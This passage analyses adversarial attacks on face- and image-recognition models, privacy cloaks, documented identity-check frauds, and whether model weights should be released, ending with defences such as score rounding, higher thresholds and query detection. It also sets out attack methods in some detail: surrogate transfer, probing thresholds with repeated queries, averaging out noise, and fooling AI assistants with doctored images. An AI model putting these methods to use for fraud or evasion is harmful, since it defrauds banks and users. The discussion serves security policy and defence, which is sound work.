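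The files contain no such difference. A detector like the one Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained would flag both portraits. If every service had to reject cloaked pictures, the bank would stop the fraudster, but the protester would lose her protection and might attract attention for trying to hide. The researchers warn that the police could target people whose cloaks they detect. Monitoring downloads would not help either, since both people downloaded the same network and altered their portraits on their own computers.

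A ban on impersonation could forbid the privacy tools but allow what this fraudster does, because Fawkes and Flux-Guard both move the user's face towards another person's, while he is only dodging. The ban would cover a thief trying to get into a stranger's account, and it would still let people hide in ways that don't match them to anyone else.

The clearest difference is that the fraudster sent an altered portrait to a bank that had asked for a true likeness, whereas the protester had promised nothing to the search engine, which took her portrait without asking. A rule could forbid people from submitting altered photographs for identity checks, whatever software they used. The bank could use a detector to find altered photographs, or take a live picture itself instead of relying on uploads. Some innocent people would also break the rule, such as a protester who sends the bank the cloaked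 portrait from her online profile, but the bank could ask them for another picture.

This rule fails if the fraudster posts his portrait on a social network so that the bank's investigators cannot find him with a search engine. He has then done exactly what the protester did, except that he is wanted for fraud. A filter could not detect that from the picture, though a court could consider it later.

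The protester also needs the cloak to last longer than the fraudster does. He may need it to work only once, when the bank checks his application, but she needs it to work for as long as the search engine keeps her photograph. Improvements in face recognition are therefore a much greater threat to her.

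## Should such models be released? The argument premise by premise

A rule about how people may use a downloaded network is hard to enforce, because they run it on their own computers. The alternative is to keep the weights from the public in the first place. The case for doing that has four premises:

1. Public weights make attacks much cheaper.
2. People who want to do harm carry out the attacks that public weights make cheaper.
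3. Withholding the weights would take those attacks away from them.
4. The loss from withholding the weights would be smaller than the harm it prevented.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. If criminals get past face checks in some other way, for example, it hardly matters how easy adversarial examples have become to make. The answer also depends on whether the harm is fooling a recognition system, using a released face model to identify strangers, or misusing a powerful general model such as the one behind a chatbot. An argument that holds for one of these harms may fail for another, and most of the evidence on adversarial examples concerns only the first.

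### Do public weights make attacks much cheaper?

Released models make attacks computationally easier. An attacker with the target's weights can compute its gradient without querying it, and an attacker with only a surrogate model still needs far fewer queries than one with neither.

How much the saving matters depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people who can apply a piece of research but could not have produced it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, while code is especially useful to people with less skill.

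Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object that researchers usually leave out much of the money and work an attack requires. In a 2021 contest they studied, teams tried to get phishing web pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's work.

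By that standard, the $17 or so that surrogates can save on queries for one picture matters little, since an hour of a skilled person's time costs more. But public weights can also save labour. Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial assistants with public CLIP encoders and a technique from 2016, without working out anything about the assistants' design. They did have to choose many of their pictures by hand, and nobody has measured how that effort compares with that of other methods, such as printing a mask.

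*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that common experimental mistakes have made black-box attacks on cloud services look more effective than they are. This doesn't clearly weaken the case for withholding weights, because if attacks that rely on queries alone work less well than researchers thought, having public weights is a greater advantage. The premise is therefore sound for computation and queries but unproven for the total resources an attack requires.

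### Do people who want to do harm use these attacks?

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. The database held 68 case studies at the end of July 2026. About 20 were incidents, and more than 40 were exercises, in which researchers or a company's own testers attacked a system to see whether they could.

In three of the incidents, people got past face checks or sold a tool for doing so. The AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists a fourth case, *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025).

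| Case | What the attackers did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Bought identity details and face photographs, turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed these to the system through a virtual camera | $77 million in fraudulent income |
| California unemployment benefits, 2020–21 | One man put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the same wig for each selfie | At least 180 false claims and $3.4 million |
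| ProKYC, 2024 | Sold criminals a tool that makes fake identity documents and matching selfie videos | Fraudulent accounts at financial services |
| Wenzhou, 2025 | Local government staff used printed masks of absent colleagues' faces | False attendance records |

These attacks got past the checks that the document was genuine or that a live person was in front of the camera. None of the attackers needed the recognition network to confuse two faces. The Shanghai system received videos of the right people, and the man in the wig was the man on the licence. Even a network that no adversarial example could fool would have accepted all of these faces.

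Criminals will probably continue to exploit those weaknesses. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists five trends expected to increase the risk to identity checks over the following 12 to 15 months. They include better face swaps and more attacks that inject false video, but not adversarial noise. The deepfake tool ProKYC was already on sale in 2024, and the OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024) collects news reports that link it to fraud at companies including Revolut and Stripe.

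An adversarial example has an advantage over these methods only in some frauds, such as those where a person will also look at the picture. A video of the victim shows the victim's face to anyone who watches it. A network can match an adversarial picture to the victim while the picture still looks like the attacker, so it might get past a member of staff. An adversarial picture can also help someone evade a search without visibly covering their face.

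Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial examples have "mostly remained a theoretical curiosity" and that simpler methods often achieve the same thing. They argue that AI assistants change this, because people now ask them whether a picture is genuine or which product to buy. A user who sees an ordinary photograph has no sign that the assistant is responding to something else. A printed mask would not work here because the picture must look normal to deceive the user.

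This use has limits too. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker with complete control over what an assistant sees. Even this attacker could not make the assistant answer "Elon Musk" when someone asks who died today, if the assistant can check the news. But the attacker could post a headline saying that a famous billionaire had died, make the assistant see a photograph of Musk instead, and ask it only "who is it?" The assistant's honest answer would then seem to confirm his death. The attacker must control the question as well as the picture for this to work.

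### Not seen and not done

Counting incidents by their database labels can give a false impression of how common adversarial examples are. A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) calls the $77 million Shanghai fraud "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system", and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under "Adversarial Example". But the steps recorded in ATLAS describe animated photographs and mention no perturbation, surrogate or gradient. The confusion comes partly from broad categories such as MITRE's *Evade AI Model*, whose definition covers both specially altered data and deepfakes.

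Many of the exercises are also poor evidence of what criminals would do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases, most of them from ATLAS, that were reported as real-world attacks. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. But exercises do show what is possible. In one, a MITRE team used a physical disguise to make a commercial face-identification service return a wrong identity that the team had chosen.

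Apruzzese and colleagues looked for malicious use in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites. In July 2022, the system classified some 9,000 pages with low confidence. Most of these differed from anything in its training data, and some of the rest used tricks that attackers have known for decades.

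MITRE's account of the same detector describes attackers who altered company logos by hand. The altered logos evaded the part of the system that detects imitation brands, but other parts still flagged the pages. These logos were adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, since the attackers changed them on purpose to make a model misclassify them, apparently without using a gradient.

The phishing data could easily have missed better attacks, because the researchers examined pages about which the detector was uncertain. PGD pushes a model towards a confident wrong answer, so a successful gradient attack might never have appeared in that sample. Apruzzese and colleagues addressed whether real attackers compute gradients on a slide from their 2023 talk, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

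Suppose that criminals have carried out N attacks with adversarial examples, and that investigators had a chance d of recognising and reporting each one. The chance of no report at all is

(1 − d)^N

If each attack has a 1% chance of being reported, 100 attacks have a 37% chance of producing no reports, and 300 attacks have a 5% chance. If each attack has only a 0.1% chance of being reported, 300 attacks still have a 74% chance of producing no reports. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against widespread use only if investigators would recognise a reasonable share of cases.

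Records are more likely to reveal adversarial examples in some crimes than in others. When someone impersonates an account holder and steals money, the victim complains and the bank investigates, though it may never examine the picture's pixel values. When someone dodges a watch list, the system reports no match, as it does for nearly everyone. The records therefore suggest that adversarial examples aren't a common way to steal money through face checks, but they provide very little evidence about dodging.

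Another reason for caution is that people outside research run these attacks when someone packages them well. Anyone who cloaks their photographs with Fawkes or LowKey is running a gradient attack, whether they know it or not. ProKYC shows that criminals also buy packaged tools. They may prefer masks and false video because these are currently cheap and on sale, and that preference could change if face checks became better at detecting false video.

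*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to get past network intrusion detectors. Part of its explanation is that outsiders cannot normally query these detectors, which does not apply to hosted recognition services because they answer their customers' queries.

### Would withholding the weights take the attack away?

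Most of these networks are already public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can stop new downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can pass to one another. Removing MobileNetV2 from its official page would therefore do almost nothing to limit attackers' access to it.

Even if every copy of MobileNetV2 disappeared, which no law could bring about, an attacker who wanted a surrogate would download another network. Arakelyan and colleagues list public backbones trained by nine methods that need no labels, and those are only some of the networks available. Some of them might be better surrogates than MobileNetV2.

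The attacker could also train a replacement. MobileNetV2 needs about 300 million multiplications and additions per picture, or 0.6 billion separate operations, and a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million pictures. With 300 passes through them, training would take

1.28 million × 300 × 0.6 billion × 3 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ operations

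A graphics card that sustained 10 trillion operations a second would finish in about 19 hours, which would cost about $40 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Small networks rarely use a card that efficiently, so the real cost might be several times higher, but a student could still afford it.

The deletion would hinder attacks on products built on MobileNetV2. A retrained network starts from new random weights, so it would not share the old weights that those products still contain, and attackers would lose the advantage of knowing a product's base model. An attacker might regain it by extracting the model from an app. According to MITRE, researchers at the company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app in 2025, including some that the app stored encrypted. A product on a hosted service would be safer because its model file never leaves the owner's servers.

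This protection exists only because, in the example, the network is deleted after developers have used it. If Google had never published MobileNetV2, developers would have built on some other public network, and attackers could have downloaded that one.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a release by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every public image-recognition network vanished, and not just one, attackers would have to spend the $40 and learn how to train a network. But one attacker could do this and share the result with the others, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a way for attackers to acquire knowledge without publication. A rule for the whole field would therefore inconvenience beginners more than it would stop organised attackers.

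Deleting a strong face-recognition model would matter more. If ArcFace, the usual choice in research on face attacks, were deleted, FaceNet and others would remain. If they vanished too, an attacker would need several photographs of each of thousands of people, and the computing time to train a replacement. Tang and colleagues put the computing cost of their surrogates at about $10,000, which would deter many individuals but would hardly deter a group that expected to steal millions. The attacker would also lose public face generators such as Arc2Face, and attacks based on similarity scores need such generators.

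CLIP would be the hardest of the three to replace. OpenAI trained the original models on 400 million captioned pictures collected from the web. Training the largest transformer version took 12 days on 256 graphics cards, or about 74,000 card-hours. That would cost about $147,000 at $2 an hour, though newer cards would do the work faster. Other groups have since released their own CLIP models, so deleting only OpenAI's would change little.

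If every CLIP model were unavailable, attackers could use the image encoders inside public assistants such as Llama 4 Maverick. If those were unavailable too, the best-tested attack on commercial assistants would have no surrogates. A query attack would be a poor replacement, because an assistant answers in sentences and usually gives no score to show whether a small change helped. Withholding weights across the field would hinder attackers most in this case, but it would also deprive everyone else of the most, since developers use CLIP to search for images, filter them and generate them.

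### Is the loss smaller than the harm?

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

This is why it often makes sense to disclose a software bug after giving the manufacturer time to fix it. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Mechanical locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He admitted that the only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

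Vulnerability to adversarial examples is hard to fix, as the flaw in the locks was. Adversarial training reduces accuracy, and developers would have to rebuild their existing products to benefit from it. The owner of a hosted service can protect all its customers with one change, but a company such as Amazon already has the weights of its own models and doesn't need MobileNetV2 to test them. The defenders who benefit from public weights are mostly small developers, academics and outside testers.

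Considering security alone, releasing a recognition network may help attackers slightly more than it helps the largest defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI research. But they leave out all benefits other than security, and say their analysis should be only one input to a decision about publishing.

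Kapoor and colleagues list more benefits of public weights. Outsiders can study the model, developers can adapt it, and users can run it without sending anyone's data to its maker. These benefits are clear for MobileNetV2, which small developers can build on and apps can run on a phone. Public weights also make privacy cloaks and exact robustness tests possible.

One benefit they list is that open models reduce the risk of many products failing together, because developers can customise them. This is less convincing for small recognition networks, since a developer who keeps nearly all of MobileNetV2's layers has customised very little of what an attacker exploits. But the alternative could be worse, because products that all used one hosted model would have even more in common.

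Kapoor and colleagues judge the danger of a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do with closed models or existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report on a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method. The table applies these steps to a fraudster who uses a public face network to alter a portrait.

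| Step | The fraudster's portrait |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | He uploads it to a bank so that it won't match the bank's pictures of known fraudsters |
| Analyse the risk without public weights | He could use a forged document, a disguise or an injected video |
| Analyse the existing defences | The bank can check documents, take a live picture or ask staff to look |
| Give evidence of the added risk | High success rates in laboratories, but no recorded fraud of this kind |
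| Analyse how hard the added risk is to defend against | Fairly easy if the bank takes its own picture, harder if it relies on uploads |
| State the uncertainties | A successful dodge might never come to light |

On this evidence, the marginal risk is low, though not zero. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven kinds of misuse of general models and found that most earlier studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk. Their finding does not show that the risk is small, and they expect the risk to change as models and defences improve.

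Their approach conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's over what to compare a release with. If the comparison includes all the networks that are already public, each new one adds almost nothing, yet a long series of harmless-looking releases could add up to a large change. If it leaves them out, a developer might withhold a useful model to prevent an attack that anyone can already carry out. Including the public networks is better for a single decision about an old model such as MobileNetV2, while leaving them out is better for a rule about future models, when the rule could still affect what is available.

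In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that some highly capable models may soon pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of release, and that developers should not publish the weights of these models, at least at first. They look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers closer access.

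Those alternatives make sense for a large model that most people would use through a hosted service anyway. They suit MobileNetV2 poorly because it is designed to run on phones, so users must be given the file itself. Choosing which researchers may study it would take a great deal of work to protect something that costs about $40 to replace. For ordinary image recognition, withholding weights would almost certainly do more harm than it would prevent.

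### Strangers' faces and general models

Several of the reasons for releasing MobileNetV2 fail when the harm is different.

| Reason for releasing the weights | Fooling a recogniser | Identifying strangers | Misusing a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker substitute would do | Often true | Mostly false for large searches | False if the misuse needs the best models |
| Attackers have simpler means | True in the recorded face frauds | Usually false | Depends on the misuse |
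| There is little recorded misuse | True for gradient attacks | Misleading, since much of the use is open and legal | False |
| Replacing the model is cheap | True for MobileNetV2, much less so for CLIP | Only partly, because it takes many labelled faces | False for the largest models |

A mediocre face network can be a good surrogate, because its adversarial examples may transfer anyway. Identifying a stranger among a million people requires a more accurate network, because the search is useful only if it produces very few false matches. Withholding the best face models could therefore prevent some searches even if weaker models stayed public. But a searcher also needs a collection of named photographs, which a model doesn't provide, so rules about collecting photographs might prevent more searches.

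The same ability also has accepted uses. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe identifying suspects from camera footage as one of the most common applications of face recognition. The argument about releasing such a model is therefore about who should be able to identify people and under what rules, and has little to do with how easily someone can fool the model.

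A powerful general model can itself do part of the harmful work, such as writing malicious code. ATLAS records a 2025 case in which Ukrainian authorities reported malware that used a language model to generate commands on infected computers, and attributed it to the Russian state-backed group APT28. Kapoor and colleagues also note that users can remove a general model's safeguards by fine-tuning its public weights. MobileNetV2 has no safeguards to remove, so this argument for withholding models does not apply to image recognition.

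Hosting a general model does not prevent all misuse. Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-2139 used customers' stolen credentials to reach the OpenAI models it hosts, then bypassed their safeguards to make illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities. But Microsoft could see the misuse and take the group to court. If the group had downloaded the weights, Microsoft would have had no account activity to see.

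Copying also becomes harder as models grow. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over worries about misuse, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt it from public information before the full release. Some took this as proof that withholding is futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Today's largest models are also far beyond what two students could train.

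Even partial copies can take a large operation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. MITRE's summary gives a total of about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. By comparison, the copies of narrow image services in the 2020 study took at most 3,320 queries.

### What governments and developers have decided

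Governments have mostly debated the release of large general models. In 2023 a US executive order asked the Department of Commerce for a report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The NTIA also used marginal risk as its standard, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out later. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

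The executive order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, thousands of times more than MobileNetV2's 3.4 million. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA by encouraging developers to release open models.

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations for general-purpose AI. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training MobileNetV2 took about 14 million times fewer operations, by the estimate above. None of these measures was designed for small recognition networks, so a government that wanted to stop attacks on image recognition by withholding weights would need a different kind of rule.

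Developers differ on whether to release model weights. OpenAI, which initially held back GPT-2, published the weights of two language models in August 2025, its first such release since GPT-2. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. It argued in its 2026 complaint that copies trained on Claude's answers lack the safeguards that prevent misuse, for example in developing biological weapons. This argument supports protecting general models with dangerous abilities, but not withholding an image classifier.

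### Publishing attack code

Whether to release attack code is a separate question from whether to release models, because the code helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe note that skilled readers can often recreate code from a paper, so publishing the code mostly helps people with less skill. For FGSM and PGD, the question no longer matters, since public tutorials already teach the basic method.

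A newer attack may depend on dozens of settings that take weeks to get right, and working code would then save an attacker real effort. A website that needs only a photograph would help many more people. That ease of use is admirable in a privacy tool like LowKey but would be worrying in an impersonation tool. Criminals already pay for products like ProKYC, so an easy impersonation tool might add more to the danger than the weights of another face-recognition network.

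Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their code because fast-moving research inevitably contains mistakes, which others can find and correct if they have the code. Only half of the papers they examined did so. Such mistakes include those described in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* and the match thresholds that face researchers copied from one another for years. Without reliable measurements, neither side of the argument over releasing models could say how dangerous the attacks are.

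Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest describing a result without releasing an easy-to-use tool, or sharing the tool only with other scientists. Releasing defensive tools can also help attackers. The developers of Grover, a model that writes false news articles, built a detector for its output. When they filtered the articles with the detector, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with the same detector could filter articles this way to evade detection.

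A finished attack on a particular product is closer to an ordinary software bug. In 2019, researchers at the company Skylight found a string of text that hid malicious files from Cylance's AI malware detector when added to them. Anyone with the string could have used it without understanding how it worked. A company can block one string quickly even if the underlying weakness takes much longer to repair, so it makes sense to warn the company before publishing.

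## What restrictions on models and services would prevent

Short of withholding everything, owners can restrict who gets a model, change the model itself, put less detail in a service's answers, or limit who may use the service. Most of these measures block only one of the four main routes of attack: computing gradients on the target's own weights, transferring adversarial examples from an unrelated surrogate, exploiting a shared base model, and querying the service.

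| Measure | What it blocks or hinders | What it leaves open | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Direct gradients and the shared base, until a copy leaks | Transfer from other models, queries | Delay and paperwork |
| Restrictive licence | Little directly | All four routes | Companies must pay or use another model |
| Encrypted phone model | Direct gradients, until someone extracts the model | Transfer, shared base, queries | Outsiders can't inspect the model |
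| Retraining more layers | Shared base | Transfer, queries | Longer training, often lower accuracy |
| Adversarial training | Small changes by any route | Large changes, some generated faces | Lower accuracy, much more computation |
| Decisions without scores | Queries guided by scores | Transfer, label-only queries | Customers and testers lose information |
| Rounded or noisy scores | Some score-guided queries | Transfer, label-only queries | Less reliable answers |
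| Higher match threshold | Impersonation | Dodging, which becomes easier | More genuine users rejected |
| Detection of query sequences | Long series of similar queries | Transfer, short or fixed sets of queries | False alarms, stored pictures |
| Customer vetting | Queries from strangers | Transfer, attacks through an approved customer's product | Small customers and auditors lose access |

### Registration and licences

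A gated download requires people to identify themselves or get approval before they receive the weights. Meta gated its first LLaMA language model in February 2023, giving it only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Gating therefore works best for a new model that few people need, and it would do nothing for MobileNetV2. Even if gating prevented leaks, attackers could still use another public network as a surrogate, and honest users would lose the automatic downloads that libraries such as Keras provide.

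A licence can forbid some uses without controlling who gets the file. InsightFace, the project that publishes the best-known ArcFace networks, put its code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. In 2025 it still limited its trained models to non-commercial research, and companies had to ask for a separate licence to use them. The terms covered models that the project's software downloads automatically, but the software did not check who was downloading them.

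Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon's service using a local face network from InsightFace, whose terms allow research use. A fraudster could have downloaded the same file and is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. The terms may still have a small indirect benefit, because companies that obey them don't build products on those weights without a separate agreement. Attackers should therefore find fewer products that share the base model.

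Withdrawing a dataset also achieves little, as the history of InsightFace's training data shows. InsightFace has distributed a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people that Microsoft took offline in 2019. Six years later, Kim and colleagues trained one of their face generators on a version of that dataset.

### Changing the model inside a product

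Encrypting the model in a phone app makes it harder for an attacker to compute its gradients directly. Huang and colleagues recommended encryption, and cited a count in which only 47 of 120 popular apps with deep-learning models protected them. But the phone has to decrypt the model to run it, so the key must be somewhere on the device, and researchers have extracted encrypted models from apps. An attacker can also run the app on as many pictures as they like without extracting the model, and the developer won't see the queries.

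Encrypting a model doesn't stop an attacker from guessing its base model, because the file name can reveal it. In one shopping app, the model's file name began with "mobilenet". Encryption also makes outside inspection harder. If every app had encrypted its models, Huang and colleagues could not have measured how many of them shared weights with public models.

A developer who wants to block attacks through the base model has to make the product less like that model. The surest way is to keep the public network's design but train it from random weights. Chin and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of every layer, using the same attack on the base model in both cases.

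| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, random start | Fooled, fine-tuned | Fooled, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 81.8% | 70.8% | 89.4% | 6.0% |
| Birds | 77.7% | 69.8% | 50.3% | 6.1% |
| Human actions | 77.2% | 51.9% | 73.8% | 5.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 75.4% | 59.9% | 54.8% | 6.7% |
| Flowers | 95.7% | 87.4% | 14.1% | 3.0% |

Few developers would accept those losses of 8 to 25 percentage points to stop an attack they may never face. They may instead be tempted to use DELTA, the most accurate method on all five tasks, which keeps a network's internal features close to those of the base model during fine-tuning. DELTA was also easier to attack than ordinary fine-tuning on every task. On flowers, attacks fooled it 43.7% of the time, compared with 14.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

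To avoid the trade-off, Chin and colleagues start with random weights but train the network to reproduce the base model's features on the developer's own pictures. They randomly switch off some features during training and average the weights from different stages, so that the network doesn't copy the base model too exactly. They report accuracy competitive with fine-tuning and much better resistance to attack. When they used the same feature training but started from the public weights, accuracy improved little and attacks succeeded much more often. The main drawback is the extra computation. Training from random weights took 90,000 steps in their experiments, three times as many as fine-tuning.

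The 2018 teacher-and-student experiments included a similar defence, which retrained every layer of the student to push its internal features away from the teacher's. On the face model, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, while accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 95.7%. The defence also defeated the test that identifies a student's teacher. Training took two hours instead of a few minutes, which is practical. But untargeted attacks succeeded 91% of the time, so the defence would stop many impersonators but very few attackers who only want the model to be wrong.

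A less computationally demanding defence in the same experiments randomly deleted some of each picture's pixels before classifying it. On the face model, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 30%, and accuracy was still 91%. On the iris model, deleting just 2% cut accuracy to 52%. An attacker who expects the deletions can include them when computing the perturbation.

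None of these defences prevents transfer from an unrelated surrogate or an attack through queries. Adversarial training can hinder all four routes, because it makes the model harder to fool with small changes. The main obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an example in which ordinary training of a small network on CIFAR-10 takes an hour on one graphics card and adversarial training takes more than 20 hours. Few product developers could supply the computing power to train a large base model this way.

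They propose to leave the base model alone and train a small filter that processes every picture before the base model receives it. Their reasoning rests on an inequality:

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + κ × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is small when a picture and its altered version get similar embeddings that differ from those of other pictures. The constant κ depends partly on how sharply the final classifier's output changes with the embedding, and if κ is large, the inequality guarantees little.

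A filter trained only to restore the original pixels may not be enough. Liu and colleagues (2025) construct a case where the filter removes almost all of the perturbation, but the classifier is so sensitive to the small remainder that it still gives a wrong answer. They therefore train the filter to keep embeddings stable as well as to reproduce the picture. They report that this makes products more robust, though it requires running an extra network on every picture.

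For face recognition, the accuracy lost to adversarial training may matter more than the extra computing. Kim and colleagues tested four adversarially trained face networks. At thresholds that would accept one in 1,000 pairs of photos of different people, the networks accepted only 13% to 52% of pairs of the same person. Looser thresholds raised this to 60% to 88%, but the networks then also accepted 7% to 17% of pairs of different people. A bank could not use either setting, though adversarial training probably caused only part of the loss, because the networks had learned from a much smaller collection of faces than current ones do.

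At the strict thresholds, the attack with generated faces never succeeded against these four networks when it used their scores. Without the scores, it succeeded up to 12% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks' scores were so unlike those of the attacker's own network that they misled the attack. A fifth network, designed to guarantee correct answers for perturbations up to a certain size, accepted 84% of genuine pairs but also matched the generated faces 76% to 91% of the time. Its guarantee covers small changes to an existing picture, not new pictures such as generated faces.

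### Less detail in the answers

A face service could return only "match" or "no match". Kim and colleagues call this a straightforward defence against their attack, which needs a similarity score for each reference face. The attacker could still rely on transfer alone, but that was much less successful against Amazon's service. Label-only attacks would also remain possible, but they usually take thousands of queries per picture when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

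The service would also have to set the threshold itself. If customers could set it, an attacker could submit the same pair of faces at different thresholds, halving the range of possible scores each time. Seven queries would locate the score to within one hundredth of the scale, so an attack that needed 100 scores would take 700 queries, which is hardly more difficult.

But a fixed threshold doesn't suit every customer, because some false matches that are acceptable in a photo album aren't acceptable at a bank. Independent testers would also lose the scores they need.

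Rounding preserves some of this information, and how well it works as a defense depends on what the service rounds. Suppose a service returned cosine similarities for embeddings of 512 numbers, and the attacker had 100 unrelated reference faces and a perfect generator. A typical score would be about 0.04 above or below zero. Rounding to one decimal place would turn about three quarters of the scores into 0 and most of the rest into 0.1 or −0.1. Together, the 100 rounded scores would still give roughly the direction of the victim's embedding. The generated face's similarity to the victim would fall only from about 0.44 to 0.37, which is above the typical threshold of 0.342.

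Rounding should work better on the confidence scale that commercial services use, because that scale puts strangers' scores close together near zero. In two comparisons of different people that Kim and colleagues show, Amazon's service returned 0.0101 and 0.0170, which both become 0 when rounded to one decimal place. A service could also report every score below 0.5 as 0. Most customers would barely notice, since they care about scores near the threshold, but the attacker would lose nearly all the information the reference faces provide. Testers studying how strangers' scores vary would lose the same information. Nobody seems to have tested this measure against the attack.

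Noise is easier to undo. Kim and colleagues suggest adding it to the scores, and accept that it may make the service less accurate. If the service adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can repeat the query and average the scores. Averaging 25 scores reduces the noise to a fifth, and at Amazon's listed rate would raise the price of 100 comparisons from 10 cents to $2.50. The service could return the same noisy score whenever it receives the same pair of images, but the attacker could then change a few pixels each time. With noise added, a genuine customer whose score is close to the threshold might also be accepted or rejected by chance.

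### Higher thresholds

The attack with generated faces works because a projection onto k reference directions keeps an average similarity of about √(k/d) to the victim, where d is the length of the embedding. To reach a match threshold τ, the attacker therefore needs

k ≥ d × τ²

With d = 512 and τ = 0.34, this gives 512 × 0.34², or about 59.2, so the attacker needs 60 reference faces. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker needs 128. The table also includes the preliminary step of comparing every reference face with every other.

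| Threshold τ | Reference faces, d = 512 | Reference faces, d = 1,024 | Preliminary comparisons, d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 60 | 119 | 1,770 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 256 | 8,128 |
| 0.7 | 251 | 502 | 31,375 |

Fees would not stop an attacker, since even the comparisons in the last row would cost about $32 at Amazon's rate if each counted as one picture. But the bound assumes that the generator turns an embedding into a face perfectly. Real generators lose some similarity, which matters more when the threshold is high. The generated face may also have to look more like the victim as k grows, because the projection comes closer to the victim's own embedding. That would make the attack less useful to someone who wants to look like a different person.

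A higher threshold rejects more genuine users because photographs of the same person vary. Suppose the similarity between two pictures of the same person averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.34 rejects about 1.5% of genuine attempts, and one of 0.5 rejects about 20%. Longer embeddings avoid those rejections but require more storage and computation, and current networks rarely use more than 1,024 numbers per embedding.

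A developer can instead train a network that suits a higher threshold. Kim and colleagues built a prototype by changing the ArcFace training method. They enforced stricter separation between different people during training, and they compared two random halves of each embedding separately so that no small group of numbers could dominate the result. The prototype's threshold was between 0.3 and 0.4, versus about 0.2 for the open networks in their tests. Generated faces matched the victim 2.5% to 15.5% of the time on the prototype, compared with 97% to 100% on two ordinary networks.

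The bound doesn't explain that result, because at a threshold of 0.4 it requires 82 reference faces and the attack used 100. The prototype may have arranged faces so differently from the attacker's network that the same mixture no longer produced the same person, or the generator may have been too imprecise. Kim and colleagues call the prototype a proof of concept and don't report how often it rejects genuine users, so it is too early to say that it avoids the usual drawback of rejecting more of them.

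### Detecting an attack from its queries

Many query attacks submit hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures. An operator can store a short fingerprint of each picture and reject any new picture whose fingerprint is too similar to a stored one, even if the two came from different accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) reported that Blacklight, a system that works this way, detected most attacks after a handful of queries.

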